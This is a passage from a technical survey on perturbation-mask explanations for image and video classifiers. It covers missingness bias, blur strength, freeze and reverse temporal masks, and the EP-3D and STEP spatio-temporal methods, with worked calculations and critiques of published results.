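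Filling hidden pixels with a constant colour can also change the classifier's output in ways that have little to do with what was hidden. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of patches. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Over 10,000 photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

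The predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient patches first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results.

The comparison model was a vision transformer, an attention network that treats a picture as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. It usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, because the transformer also coped better than the ResNet with black patches, but leaving the patches out worked better still. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures with half their patches blacked out also reduced the bias. However, this produces a new network, and explanations of it may not hold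 for the frozen model that a user wants to understand.

Missingness bias affects learned masks directly. Jain and colleagues optimised masks for a ResNet-50 with the 2017 deletion loss, using a 14 by 14 grid and black as the replacement. Blacking out the patches these masks ranked highest changed the predictions no faster than blacking out random patches. Black patches disrupted the network wherever they fell, so the test could hardly distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The result therefore doesn't prove that the masks were wrong, but it does mean that neither the masks nor the test can be trusted much with this replacement. Leaving patches out of a transformer doesn't directly solve the problem for mask optimisation, because gradient descent needs mask values between 0 and 1, and the transformer either receives a patch or doesn't.

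### Generated infill

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tried to keep the altered picture realistic. They ask what the classifier would answer, on average, if it saw plausible content in the hidden region:

score(visible part) = average of f(visible part + infill), over infills that an image generator proposes.

The generator needs a mask that marks each pixel as either missing or present, so it can't use a value of 0.5. FIDO therefore learns the probability that each pixel stays visible. At each step it draws a batch of on-off masks from these probabilities, fills in the missing pixels with the generator, runs the classifier on the results and adjusts the probabilities. The whole process takes about a minute per photograph.

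Chang and colleagues compared six replacements on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using a ResNet classifier and masks that preserve the class. The "local average" fills each gap with the mean of the visible pixels around it, and the last two columns are neural image generators. For both measures, lower is better:

| | Mean colour | Blur | Noise | Local average | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
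| Saliency metric | 0.836 | 0.766 | 0.728 | 0.543 | 0.433 | −0.021 |
| Localisation error | 53.1% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 57.0% |

The saliency metric draws the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges its contents to full picture size and runs the classifier on them. It then takes the logarithm of the box's share of the picture, counting any share below 5% as 5%, and subtracts the logarithm of the class probability. A small box whose contents the classifier still recognises therefore gets a low value. The metric uses no replacement content, so the GAN's lead does not come from scoring a map with its own infill. Another test in the same paper, which removed pixels and filled the gaps with the same GAN, does favour it.

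The GAN had the highest localisation error of the six. This error is the share of photographs where the box around the highlighted pixels overlaps too little with a box drawn by a person. Chang and colleagues had expected a poor match, because a few pixels can decide the classification without filling the object's outline.

Realistic infill worked better with some kinds of mask than with others. When Chang and colleagues turned the continuous masks of the 2017 method into on-off masks and filled the gaps with the GAN, the saliency metric ranged from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the threshold. FIDO did better on the same 1,000 photographs, scoring −0.092. Chang and colleagues also saw more stray marks in deletion masks than in preservation masks, especially when the mean colour replaced the hidden pixels. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because the optimiser can lower the score of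 one class by raising any of the other 999.

The main weakness of generated infill is that it can restore the evidence the mask was supposed to hide. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after VAE or GAN infill than after blur, noise or the mean colour. They count this as a success because hiding random pixels should not remove the object. But a generator that can rebuild an object from scattered pixels may also rebuild one that the mask is meant to remove.

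Picard and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the mask hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the picture shows a winter scene, so the score stays high and the snow appears unimportant. If the mask hides the dog, the generator may fill that area with snow too, which adds to the evidence for a husky. Generated infill therefore measures whether a region contains information that the rest of the picture lacks, not whether the classifier uses the region. The difference should be even larger for clips, because neighbouring frames often show almost exactly what the mask hides.

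### Removing information without leaving the training data

Picard and colleagues measured this conflict on ImageNet photographs for 11 replacements, including noise, single values, local averages, shuffled pixels and changes to the picture's frequency spectrum. They judged how much information a replacement removes by how far the classifier's raw class scores fall, and how unusual the result is by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Replacements that removed more information also moved the pictures further from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

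They then optimised a separate replacement image for each network until the features entering the network's final layer were close to zero, so the image carried almost no evidence for any class. This gave a better compromise than the fixed replacements. The images differed greatly between networks, so an image that looks empty to a person, or carries no evidence for one classifier, can still carry evidence for another classifier.

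Vasu and colleagues prefer blur to black or a mean frame because it keeps the coarse content of the clip and so stays closer to the training data. But that coarse content can also support the prediction. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with blur, the missingness bias was smaller but still present, and they could roughly recognise the subject of a photograph that was blurred all over. A stronger blur hides more of this evidence but moves the clip further from the training data.

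### How strong a blur is

A Gaussian blur turns each pixel into a weighted average of its neighbours, where a neighbour k pixels away has the weight w_k = exp(−k²/2σ²). To see what it leaves, take vertical stripes whose brightness follows cos(2πx/P), so that they repeat every P pixels. The neighbours on the left and right of a pixel have equal weights, and

cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b),

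so the blurred stripes keep their position and spacing. Only their contrast changes, by the factor

C = Σ w_k cos(2πk/P) / Σ w_k.

If the sum runs far enough in both directions, this is almost exactly exp(−2π²σ²/P²). For σ = 20 and P = 100, the exponent is −2π² × 400/10,000 = −0.79, so the blur leaves exp(−0.79) = 45% of the contrast.

Software has to stop the sum somewhere. Vasu and colleagues set σ to 20 pixels but use a kernel 31 pixels wide, so k runs only from −15 to 15. The kernel ends at 15/20 = 0.75σ, where the weight is still 75% of its value at the centre. Over these 31 positions the weights add up to 28.16 and the weights times the cosines to 24.24, so C = 24.24/28.16 = 0.86. The same σ now leaves 86% of the contrast. The effect on wider and narrower stripes is:

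| Stripes repeat every | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 20, full Gaussian | 4% | 45% | 82% |
| σ = 20, 31-pixel kernel | 51% | 86% | 96% |

The short kernel blurs about as much as a full Gaussian with σ = 8.6. Raising σ hardly helps unless the kernel also grows. With a very large σ, a 31-pixel kernel becomes a plain average, which still leaves 85% of the contrast in patterns that repeat every 100 pixels. A common rule is to extend the kernel three σ to each side, or 121 pixels in total for σ = 20. Jain and colleagues also cut their kernel short, using 21 pixels for σ = 10. This leaves about 94% of the contrast in the same patterns, against 82% for a full Gaussian, and may partly explain why they could still recognise the blurred photographs.

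A stripe pattern that repeats every 100 pixels has light and dark bands 50 pixels wide, roughly a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel frame. A plate or a hand can be this large. If a classifier can recognise such an object from its coarse shape, a preservation mask may leave the object out because the blurred copy already shows that shape. The mask then covers less than the evidence the classifier uses. Vasu and colleagues used the same blur for the two older mask methods in their comparison, so the blur alone does not explain why their own masks are smaller, but all the masks may omit coarse evidence.

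The effect of a blur's width in pixels also depends on the frame size. At 112 by 112 pixels, an object covers half as many pixels in each direction as it does at 224 by 224, so a blur with the same σ and kernel removes much more of its detail.

Running the classifier on the fully blurred clip before optimising the mask shows whether the blur is strong enough. The score for the chosen class should be near the level expected without evidence, which for 174 equally common classes is 1/174, or about 0.006. If the original clip scores 0.90 and the blurred one 0.50, the mask can explain only the difference of 0.40, because the evidence behind the other 0.50 survives the blur. A stronger blur is then needed. The check is more reliable over many clips. If the classifier labels fully blurred clips correctly more often than chance, the blur leaves usable evidence.

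When a classifier sees only replacement content, its probabilities across all classes should be fairly even, or close to the class frequencies in the training data. A low score for one class is not enough, because a black clip may score close to zero for *put-down plate* only because the classifier is confident that it shows something else. When Picard and colleagues gave a classifier images made up only of replacement content, it made confident predictions for most of the replacements they tried. Testing a finished mask with a second kind of replacement, as Fong and Vedaldi did, is also worthwhile.

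### Movement that survives the blur

Blurring each frame of a clip removes detail but leaves the coarse movement between frames. If an object moves 20 pixels to the right, its blurred copy does too, because the blur is the same everywhere except near the edges of the frame. Suppose an evenly lit hand, 60 pixels wide and 60 high, moves this far between consecutive frames of an eight-frame clip. A 31-pixel kernel averages the pixels in the middle of the hand only with other pixels of the hand, so their brightness doesn't change. The classifier still receives a bright patch that moves 140 pixels to the right at the original speed.

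This matters for datasets such as Something-Something V2, which has separate classes for pushing something from left to right and from right to left. The blurred patch may be enough to tell these classes apart. A deletion mask that blurs the hand in every frame could then leave the score high, making the hand look unimportant even though the classifier relies on its movement. A preservation mask could hide nearly the whole clip and still keep the score. A stronger blur spreads and weakens the patch, but even a blur that turns each frame into a single colour preserves changes in overall brightness between frames.

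One way to test how much a particular classifier uses this movement is to compare its score on the fully blurred clip with its score on a frozen version, in which every frame is a copy of one blurred frame. If the frozen version scores clearly lower, the classifier was probably using movement that survived the blur.

Blurring along the time axis has nearly the opposite effect. Each pixel becomes an average of the same pixel in neighbouring frames, so a still background stays sharp and moving objects turn into trails. If the previous, current and next frames are weighted ¼, ½ and ¼, the hand appears in three overlapping positions in each frame. The trail still moves 20 pixels to the right from one frame to the next, so a short blur in time weakens the movement without removing its direction or speed.

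Only the mean frame, repeated through the whole clip, removes movement completely. The blurred trail in it can still show the path of a moving hand, but not its direction. The mean frame may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is why Vasu and colleagues reject it. They also reject blended frames, which leave ghost images, and use copies of the nearest visible frame instead. Freezing or reversing part of a clip also changes its movement while keeping every frame sharp.

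## Early 2020: a mask over frames that freezes or reverses motion

*Interpreting Video Features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) applied the learned mask to time instead of space. The mask has one value per frame and perturbs the clip's motion by freezing or reversing frames. A value of 1 perturbs a frame and 0 leaves it unchanged, which is the opposite of the usual convention.

They wanted to compare the frames that I3D, a network of 3D convolutions, depends on with those that a convolutional LSTM depends on. A convolutional LSTM is a recurrent network that stores its memory as a grid of features, which preserves the layout of the picture from frame to frame. They tested both networks on Something-Something V2 and on KTH Actions, in which 25 people perform six actions such as running and handclapping.

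### Freezing frames

Freezing replaces a frame with a copy of the one before it. With x for the original frames, p for the altered ones and m for the mask, the rule for frame i is

pᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) × xᵢ + mᵢ × pᵢ₋₁.

The copy comes from the previous altered frame, so a run of ones repeats the last frame before the run. The first frame has no predecessor and never changes. If a single brightness value stands for each frame, a four-frame clip works out as follows:

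| Frame | Original | Mask | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | unchanged | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 × 20 + 1 × 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 1 × 40 + 0 × 20 | 40 |

The third result happens to equal the original second frame, but it is a blend of frames 1 and 3. In a real clip of a moving hand, the blend would show two half-transparent hands, one in each position, so a fractional mask value adds a ghost image rather than just slowing the movement.

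The rule also determines how much influence the classifier has on each mask value. If gᵢ is the gradient of the class score with respect to altered frame i, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂mᵢ = (pᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ) × (gᵢ + mᵢ₊₁ gᵢ₊₁ + mᵢ₊₁ mᵢ₊₂ gᵢ₊₂ + …),

added up over all pixels and colours. The first bracket takes the place of X − B in the earlier formula. When nothing has moved, it is zero and only the penalties affect the mask value. The later terms arise because a copied frame carries over into the next ones for as long as their mask values are above 0. In the example, lowering the second mask value from 1 to 0.9 changes frame 2 from 10 to 11 and frame 3 from 20 to 20.5.

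A freeze mask therefore misses evidence that stays in view. If a classifier recognises *put-down plate* from the plate alone, and the plate is visible from the start, freezing the whole clip leaves the score high.

However, freezing does not completely separate movement from appearance. When a runner enters an empty scene, copying the last empty frame removes the runner as well as the motion. Freezing also creates jumps. If a ball moves through positions 1 to 8 and the mask freezes frames 3 to 5, the ball appears at 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 7, 8. The score may fall because of the jump from 2 to 6, which was not in the original clip.

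### Learning the mask

The loss is a deletion loss of the 2017 kind, with an L1 penalty on the number of perturbed frames, total variation along the time axis and the class score:

λ₁ × Σmᵢ + λ₂ × Σ|mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|³ + f(X′).

On their project page, Mänttäri and colleagues give λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02 for Something-Something, and twice these values for KTH. Fully freezing five neighbouring frames in the middle of a Something-Something clip adds a penalty of 5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09, so it lowers the total loss only if the class score falls by more than that. As with images, the power of 3 favours gradual edges, which here encourages the fractional values that blend frames.

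The optimiser adjusts numbers that can take any value, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts each number z into a mask value between 0 and 1. The mask starts in the middle of the clip, and Adam then runs for 300 steps. Fong and Vedaldi also started their image masks in the centre, and they report in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes"* (2017) that this worked better than starting with random or uniform masks.

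The starting values may matter even more for the temporal mask, because the listed learning rate is only 0.001. Adam usually changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so 300 steps can change it by about 0.3. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, which limits the change in the mask value to about 0.075. If the experiments used this rate, only frames whose mask values started close to the display cut-off could switch between selected and not selected.

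Clips this short can also be searched directly. A 16-frame clip has only 120 unbroken sections that freezing can change, so testing them all takes 120 forward passes, while the optimiser needs 300 forward and 300 backward passes. Mänttäri and colleagues contrast their method with Satkin and Hebert's (2010), which tests every possible crop of a video and takes time roughly proportional to the square of its length. Gradient descent has the advantage for longer clips and for masks with several separate sections. Frame Shapley values, which average a frame's effect over many combinations of other frames, can also be computed without the optimiser.

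### Reversing frames

The reverse operation selects every frame with a mask value above 0.1 and plays each unbroken run of selected frames backwards. For example, the mask 0, 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.05, 0, 0 selects frames 3 to 5 and gives the order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6, 7, 8. All the original frames remain, and none are blended.

The threshold makes gradient descent difficult. Raising the value for frame 4 from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change the clip, so the gradient of the class score is zero. Lowering it below 0.1 splits the section into two single frames, which have nothing to reverse, so the clip returns to its original order. The gradient doesn't indicate this change in advance. Without a gradient from the classifier, only the penalties would move the mask, and they would shrink it.

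Mänttäri and colleagues do not state how they obtained the mask for reversing. They report one average mask length for each classifier and dataset, and their conclusion compares freezing "the most salient frames" with reversing them, so they probably learned the mask by freezing and then reversed the frames it selected. That would avoid the problem with the gradient, but the reverse score would then be measured on frames chosen for freezing. The two operations would also differ in strength, since a mask value of 0.15 replaces only 15% of a frame when freezing but includes the whole frame in the reversal.

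Reversing a section of frames also changes an action much less than reversing the whole action. If only frames 4 to 8 run backwards, an object that moves from left to right still starts on the left and ends on the right.

### I3D and the convolutional LSTM

Mänttäri and colleagues trained both classifiers from scratch and gave them the same evenly spaced frames from each video. As a first check, they reversed whole clips. On Something-Something, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 for I3D and from 0.23 to 0.05 for the LSTM. On KTH, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 for I3D and from 0.84 to 0.78 for the LSTM, probably because the KTH actions look different from one another even without movement.

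They then computed masks for 1,575 Something-Something clips of 16 frames and 863 KTH clips of 32 frames. I3D's masks were shorter on both datasets. The average number of selected frames, with the standard deviation, was:

| Dataset | I3D | Convolutional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 6.2 ± 3.3 | 9.9 ± 4.1 |
| KTH | 10.6 ± 8.5 | 15.2 ± 5.7 |

I3D's masks thus covered 39% of an average Something-Something clip and the LSTM's 62%. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D reacts to shorter, more specific events. In a clip of two objects passing each other, for instance, its mask selected only the frames in which they first pass. The class scores for this clip and two others were:

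| Action in the clip | Classifier | Original | Frozen | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects pass each other | I3D | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.414 |
| | LSTM | 0.788 | 0.392 | 0.537 |
| Two objects move apart | I3D | 0.994 | 0.083 | 0.856 |
| | LSTM | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.125 |
| An object moves up | I3D | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| | LSTM | 0.546 | 0.121 | 0.764 |

Freezing reduced I3D's score to almost zero in all three clips, while the LSTM's score fell to between a fifth and three fifths of its original value. Reversing the frames of the rising object even raised the LSTM's score.

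The masks can also help explain errors. In another clip, somebody lifts a transparent ruler from a tiled floor, and I3D classified this as *taking one of many similar things on the table*. The mask selected the last four frames, during the lift. Because a temporal mask cannot show which part of a frame matters, Mänttäri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted two lines on the floor. They suggest I3D may have treated these lines as more rulers. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by editing out the lines.

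### Does I3D rely on shorter events?

A short deletion mask is weak evidence that a classifier relies on a short event. As in the earlier plate example, a deletion mask is short when the classifier needs several moments together and long when any one of them is enough. I3D's shorter masks could therefore mean that it needs an unbroken sequence, and the LSTM's longer ones that it can recognise the action from any of several moments. A preservation mask would test more directly whether a classifier relies on a short event. I3D's masks may also be shorter because its filters span only a few frames, so a sudden jump between frames may disrupt them wherever it occurs. Freezing randomly placed sections of the same length would show how large this effect is.

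The classifiers differ in size and accuracy as well as in how they treat time. I3D has 12.5 million parameters and the LSTM 1.3 million, although Mänttäri and colleagues tried larger LSTMs and found no significant improvement. To reduce the effect of the accuracy gap, they used only 11 of the 174 Something-Something classes, chosen because the two classifiers performed similarly on them. They included both easy and hard classes, since a good classifier might use different features from a poor one. This only partly controls for accuracy, because I3D still did better on all 11 classes, with an average F1 score of about 0.55 against the LSTM's 0.45. KTH is a better comparison because the two classifiers' scores are almost equal there, and I3D's masks were still shorter.

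A more serious problem is that the masks lowered the LSTM's score less than I3D's. The project page gives scores for 22 more clips, which Mänttäri and colleagues selected at random, two from each class. Freezing reduced I3D's score to 11% of its original value or less in every clip. The LSTM's score never fell below 13% of its original value, and in five clips it rose, once from 0.123 to 0.375. A deletion mask that raises the score has failed, since an empty mask would give a lower loss, and its length doesn't show which frames the classifier needs.

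The KTH results include a similar failure. For a clip of handclapping, Mänttäri and colleagues note that each classifier's mask covers at least one full cycle of the movement. Freezing the selected frames lowered I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, but the LSTM's score rose from 0.996 to 0.997. The LSTM evidently did not need the movement in those frames, so we can learn little from its mask covering a full cycle.

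Mänttäri and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks handle time. I3D compresses the clip step by step, and its final answer depends on a few high-level features that a short disturbance can destroy. The LSTM passes memory states from the entire clip to its final layer, so a mask has to disturb more frames to remove the same information. They also point out that the length penalty often stops the LSTM's mask from growing before the score has fallen completely, which would make the true difference larger than 6.2 against 9.9 frames.

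But the penalty cannot explain all the weak LSTM masks. In a clip of a camera turning downwards, the LSTM's mask covered all or nearly all the frames and lowered the score from 0.158 to 0.063. If all sixteen mask values were 1, they would add 0.16 to the loss, bringing it to about 0.22, which is higher than the 0.158 an empty mask would have given. So unless many of the values were well below 1, the optimiser stopped at a mask that was too long. Vanishing gradients in the recurrent network, a mask that hardly changed from its starting values, or both could have caused this. Some of the LSTM's masks may therefore be too short and others too long, and the average does not show which error is more common.

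Mänttäri and colleagues also conclude that reversal hurts the LSTM more than I3D, relative to freezing. They base this partly on the drop ratio,

(original score − frozen score) / (original score − reversed score),

which averaged 8.4 ± 47 for I3D and 2.6 ± 6.9 for the LSTM on Something-Something. A t-test found the difference in means significant (p < 10⁻⁶), but the averages themselves are fragile. When reversal barely changes the score, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes huge. Two of the I3D clips on the project page, both of objects passing each other, have ratios of about 43 and 1. Mänttäri and colleagues left out clips in which either drop was 0.001 or less. When they lowered this limit to 10⁻⁹, I3D's average rose to 215 ± 6,346 and the LSTM's to 4.9 ± 47.6. Both limits exclude every clip whose score rose after freezing, so the ratio ignores the failed masks.

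The LSTM's lower ratio can also result from freezing having less effect on it. In the table above, reversing the frames in which two objects pass lowered I3D's score by 59% and the LSTM's by only 32%. The LSTM's ratio is still slightly lower, 1.6 against 1.7, because freezing also lowered its score less.

Broomé, Kjellström, Pokropek and colleagues later ran a related comparison with tighter controls in *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021). They trained a 3D convolutional network, a convolutional LSTM and TimeSformer on Diving48, a video dataset of 48 kinds of dive. They then tested the networks on clips with the divers masked out and on clips with only the background blurred. A network that has learned to recognize the dives should do much worse when the divers are masked out.

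When the networks had the same number of layers and the same accuracy of 38.3%, the 3D network was 1.09 times as accurate without the divers as with them, while the LSTM was only 0.67 times as accurate. But when Broomé and colleagues gave all the networks about 14 million parameters, the differences shrank and the 3D network handled the altered clips best. Network size can therefore explain part of the apparent effect of architecture. Broomé and colleagues did not compute temporal masks, so it is unknown whether the difference in mask length would remain under the same controls.

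## 2020 to 2021: one mask over space and time

Mänttäri and colleagues needed Grad-CAM to show which part of a frame mattered, because their masks had only one value per frame. Li and colleagues instead used one mask covering every pixel of every frame, so a single optimisation selects both the regions and the moments that matter. They posted a first version in May 2020 as *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Explanations for Spatio-temporal Networks* and tested the method on more clips in 2021. Their masks are preservation masks, in which a value of 1 again keeps a pixel visible and a Gaussian blur replaces what is hidden.

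### One area budget for the whole clip

The simpler of their two methods, EP-3D, applies the fixed area budget of the 2019 extremal perturbations to the clip as a whole. For a budget v it minimises

λ × ‖sort(M) − r_v‖² − f(X′),

where the first term is the sorted penalty from 2019, now computed over all the mask values in the clip at once, and r_v is its template of ones and zeros. At 112 by 112 pixels, a budget of 10% keeps 20,070 pixels of a 16-frame clip visible. The optimiser can spread them evenly, at about 1,254 per frame, or spend them all on less than two full frames.

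Sharing the budget makes a difference when the evidence is uneven in time. Take a toy clip of two frames with four pixels each and a budget of 25%, or two visible pixels. The mask values are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 in frame 1, where nothing happens yet, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in frame 2. With one template for the whole clip, the penalty is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.21,

and it pushes the two large values in frame 2 towards 1. With a separate 25% budget for each frame, the penalty would be 0.66 for frame 1 and 0.75 for frame 2. It would push the value 0.2 up and the value 0.8 down, so the finished mask would mark a pixel in a frame that contributes nothing.

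As Fong and colleagues did with photographs, Li and colleagues then repeat the optimisation with different budgets to find the smallest sufficient one.

EP-3D's masks are smooth within each frame. The optimiser adjusts a 16 by 16 grid of values per frame, or 4,096 values for the clip, and the smooth maximum from 2019 enlarges each grid to full size. But nothing connects one frame's grid to the next. In an example with a 15% budget, Li and colleagues show masks keeping large areas in some frames and almost nothing in others, which breaks up the evidence and lowers the class probability.

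Gaps in time can also produce adversarial masks. Suppose a pixel has a constant brightness of 0.9, its blurred value is 0.5, and a filter in the network subtracts each frame from the next. The filter outputs 0 on the original clip. If the mask shows the pixel only in every other frame, the brightness alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, and the filter's output alternates between 0.4 and −0.4, as if something were moving. An optimiser can use this false movement to raise the class score, much as an image mask can use speckles.

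### Why not penalise changes between frames

As a remedy, Li and colleagues considered penalising second-order differences between the masks of neighbouring frames. For one pixel position, this difference is m_{t−1} − 2m_t + m_{t+1}. They rejected the penalty because it tends to make the mask the same in every frame, so that it no longer reflects what individual frames contain.

Suppose the mask follows a moving hand, which covers a certain pixel only in the third of five frames. The mask values at this pixel are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The second-order differences are 1, −2 and 1, and their squares add up to a penalty of 6. The penalty would be zero if the mask kept the pixel visible in all five frames or hid it in all five. Since the hand enters and leaves many pixels, the mask with the lowest penalty is a fixed window that doesn't follow the hand.

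### The ellipsoid penalty

Li and colleagues assume that the evidence in a video usually lasts for a while and changes position gradually, so the visible region should look like a tube running through the clip. No fixed formula describes tubes of every shape. Their second method, STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), therefore constrains small pieces of the tube instead. It adds one penalty to EP-3D, which works as follows:

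1. Move a small ellipsoid, 11 by 11 pixels wide and 7 frames long, through the mask, and record the average mask value inside it at each position.
2. Sort these averages from largest to smallest.
3. Compare them with a template of ones followed by zeros, and add up the squared differences.

An average is close to 1 only if the mask keeps nearly the whole ellipsoid visible. Scattered pixels give many averages in between, which fit neither the ones nor the zeros. With L_S for the original sorted penalty and L_K for the new one, STEP minimises

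λ₁ × L_S + λ₂ × L_K − f(X′).

In the 2021 version, λ₂ starts much smaller than λ₁ and rises to a comparable value after the first few steps. Li and colleagues report that this speeds up convergence while still controlling the shape of the visible region.

A single row of nine pixels, three of them visible, gives a simple example of the same penalty. A window three pixels wide that moves three pixels at a time produces three averages. The template is 1, 0, 0, because three visible pixels can fill one window.

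| Mask | Averages | Squared differences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111000000 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 100100100 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 | 0.67 |
| 011100000 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 1/9 + 1/9 + 0 | 0.22 |

The scattered mask gets the highest penalty, as intended. But the block 011100000 is just as compact as 111000000 and still gets a penalty of 0.22, because it lies across two windows. The penalty is therefore lower for blocks that line up with the grid of window positions, even though that grid has nothing to do with the classifier.

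The extent of this preference depends on the stride, the distance the ellipsoid moves between positions. The 2020 paper gives a single stride of 11. If that applied in time as well, then without padding the ellipsoid would fit into a 16-frame clip at only one position, covering frames 1 to 7, and the penalty would ignore the other nine frames. The 2021 version gives a stride of 11 in space and 1 in time, with no padding, so the grid affects only where the mask lies within a frame. A block is never more than about five pixels from the nearest grid position, which is a small shift in a frame 112 pixels wide. Moving the ellipsoid one pixel at a time would remove the preference, but the program would have to sort 104,040 averages per step instead of 1,000.

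The ellipsoid also has a nominal length of seven frames but is effectively only five frames long. According to the formula in the 2020 paper, its seven slices contain 1, 45, 69, 81, 69, 45 and 1 pixels, 311 in total, so the outermost slices hardly count. A region visible for only the middle three frames fills 219 of the 311 pixels, or 70%, and the penalty pushes the mask to extend or drop that region.

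If 16 frames represent a ten-second video, the first and last of five neighbouring frames are two and a half seconds apart, which is much longer than a hand takes to let go of a plate. A classifier that recognises *put-down plate* from the release alone would need a mask that is visible for one or two frames, and STEP discourages such masks even when they are correct. The map may then make the classifier appear to rely on a longer event than it does.

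The area budget determines the number of ones in the template. A 10% budget of 20,070 pixels can fill about 65 ellipsoids of 311 pixels, so about 65 of the 1,000 averages should be close to 1. The 2021 version calculates the target differently but gets nearly the same number, about 61 for an ellipsoid of this size. Li and colleagues also tried a cylinder instead of the ellipsoid, and it worked about as well, so the exact shape seems to matter little.

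### The pull of the first and last frames

Without the ellipsoid penalty, the masks tended to select the first and last frames of a clip. One likely reason is that visible frames at either end cause fewer of the abrupt changes between sharp and blurred frames that could disturb a 3D network's prediction. In R(2+1)D, the filters along the time axis cover three frames. If the mask shows three neighbouring frames in the middle of the clip and blurs the rest, one filter position covers only sharp frames, while four cover a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. If the three visible frames are at the very start, two positions contain no blurred frame, and only two contain a mixture. One of the two positions without blurred frames extends beyond the start of the clip and takes in zeros there, but this also happened with every training clip, so the network has adapted to it.

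The ends of a clip can also contain good evidence. The first frame of *put-down plate* may show the plate in the hand, and the last may show it on the table. To test whether this content or the network's treatment of the ends is responsible, one could add a few frames of the original video before and after the clip and compute the mask again. The visible region would stay with the old first and last frames if their content were responsible, and would move to the new ones otherwise.

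The ellipsoid penalty discourages the mask from covering the first and last frames. With no padding, frame 1 belongs only to the outermost slice of the ellipsoid, which has a single pixel for each 11 by 11 block. Mask area on frame 1 does almost nothing to fill an ellipsoid, so the optimiser can satisfy the penalty better by placing that area further inside the clip. This is partly a side effect of how the program handles the edges, so it would reduce the preference for the first frame even in clips where that frame is decisive.

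### R(2+1)D and a VGG16-LSTM

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested both methods on two very different classifiers, the 3D network R(2+1)D and the recurrent VGG16-LSTM, which uses VGG16 as its image network.

Li and colleagues took their clips from two collections. UCF101-24 has 24 human actions, with boxes drawn around the people performing them. Its test set contained 120 videos. EPIC-Kitchens consists of kitchen videos from head-mounted cameras. They used its 20 most common object classes for a spatial test and its 20 most common action classes for a temporal one, with 100 clips each. They computed masks for budgets from 2% to 30%.

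The two classifiers had similar accuracy on each task, which makes them easier to compare than Mänttäri and colleagues' pair. R(2+1)D classified 57% of the object clips and 77% of the action clips correctly, and the VGG16-LSTM 55% and 81%. On UCF101-24, R(2+1)D scored 100% and the VGG16-LSTM 97%. Li and colleagues attribute these results to pre-training on UCF101, so the UCF101-24 masks may be a better guide to how the networks handle familiar videos than to how they handle new ones.

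In the spatial pointing game on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, EP-3D hit the box 47.6% of the time and STEP 56.7%. For the temporal pointing game, Li and colleagues joined part of each action clip to the neighbouring background frames. With R(2+1)D, EP-3D succeeded on 34% of these clips and STEP on 47%.

The ellipsoid penalty improved both results on this network, but the temporal gain is uncertain. It is 13 clips out of 100, with a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of results are independent. A preference for the ends of the clip also makes the gain harder to interpret, because when the background precedes the action, a map that always peaks at the last frame scores a hit even if it contains no information about the classifier.

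The results on the VGG16-LSTM were less favorable to STEP. In the spatial game on UCF101-24, Gaussian smoothing reached 54.3%, slightly more than STEP's 52.7%. Smoothing evidently helps, but this result gives no reason to prefer an ellipsoid to a simpler filter. In the temporal game, excitation backprop scored 57% and STEP 49%. Excitation backprop has a version made for recurrent networks, and the paper that introduced it also defined this VGG16-LSTM, so its good result is not surprising. The eight-clip gap is again close to what chance could produce.

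On the kitchen objects, STEP's hit rate was near 9% with either network. In 2021 Li and colleagues blamed the low rate on small objects and fast camera movement. The collection provides only one box for every 30 frames, so the box may no longer surround the object in the frames given to the classifier. With hit rates this low, the test is weak evidence about which method is better.

### How much of a clip each network needs

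The smallest mask area that kept the class probability high enough averaged 17.0% of the clip for R(2+1)D and 28.0% for the VGG16-LSTM, equivalent to 2.7 and 4.5 full frames of a 16-frame clip. R(2+1)D, the convolutional network, needed less evidence, just as I3D had shorter masks than the convolutional LSTM in Mänttäri and colleagues' study. Unlike the masks in that study, these were preservation masks, which measure sufficient evidence directly.

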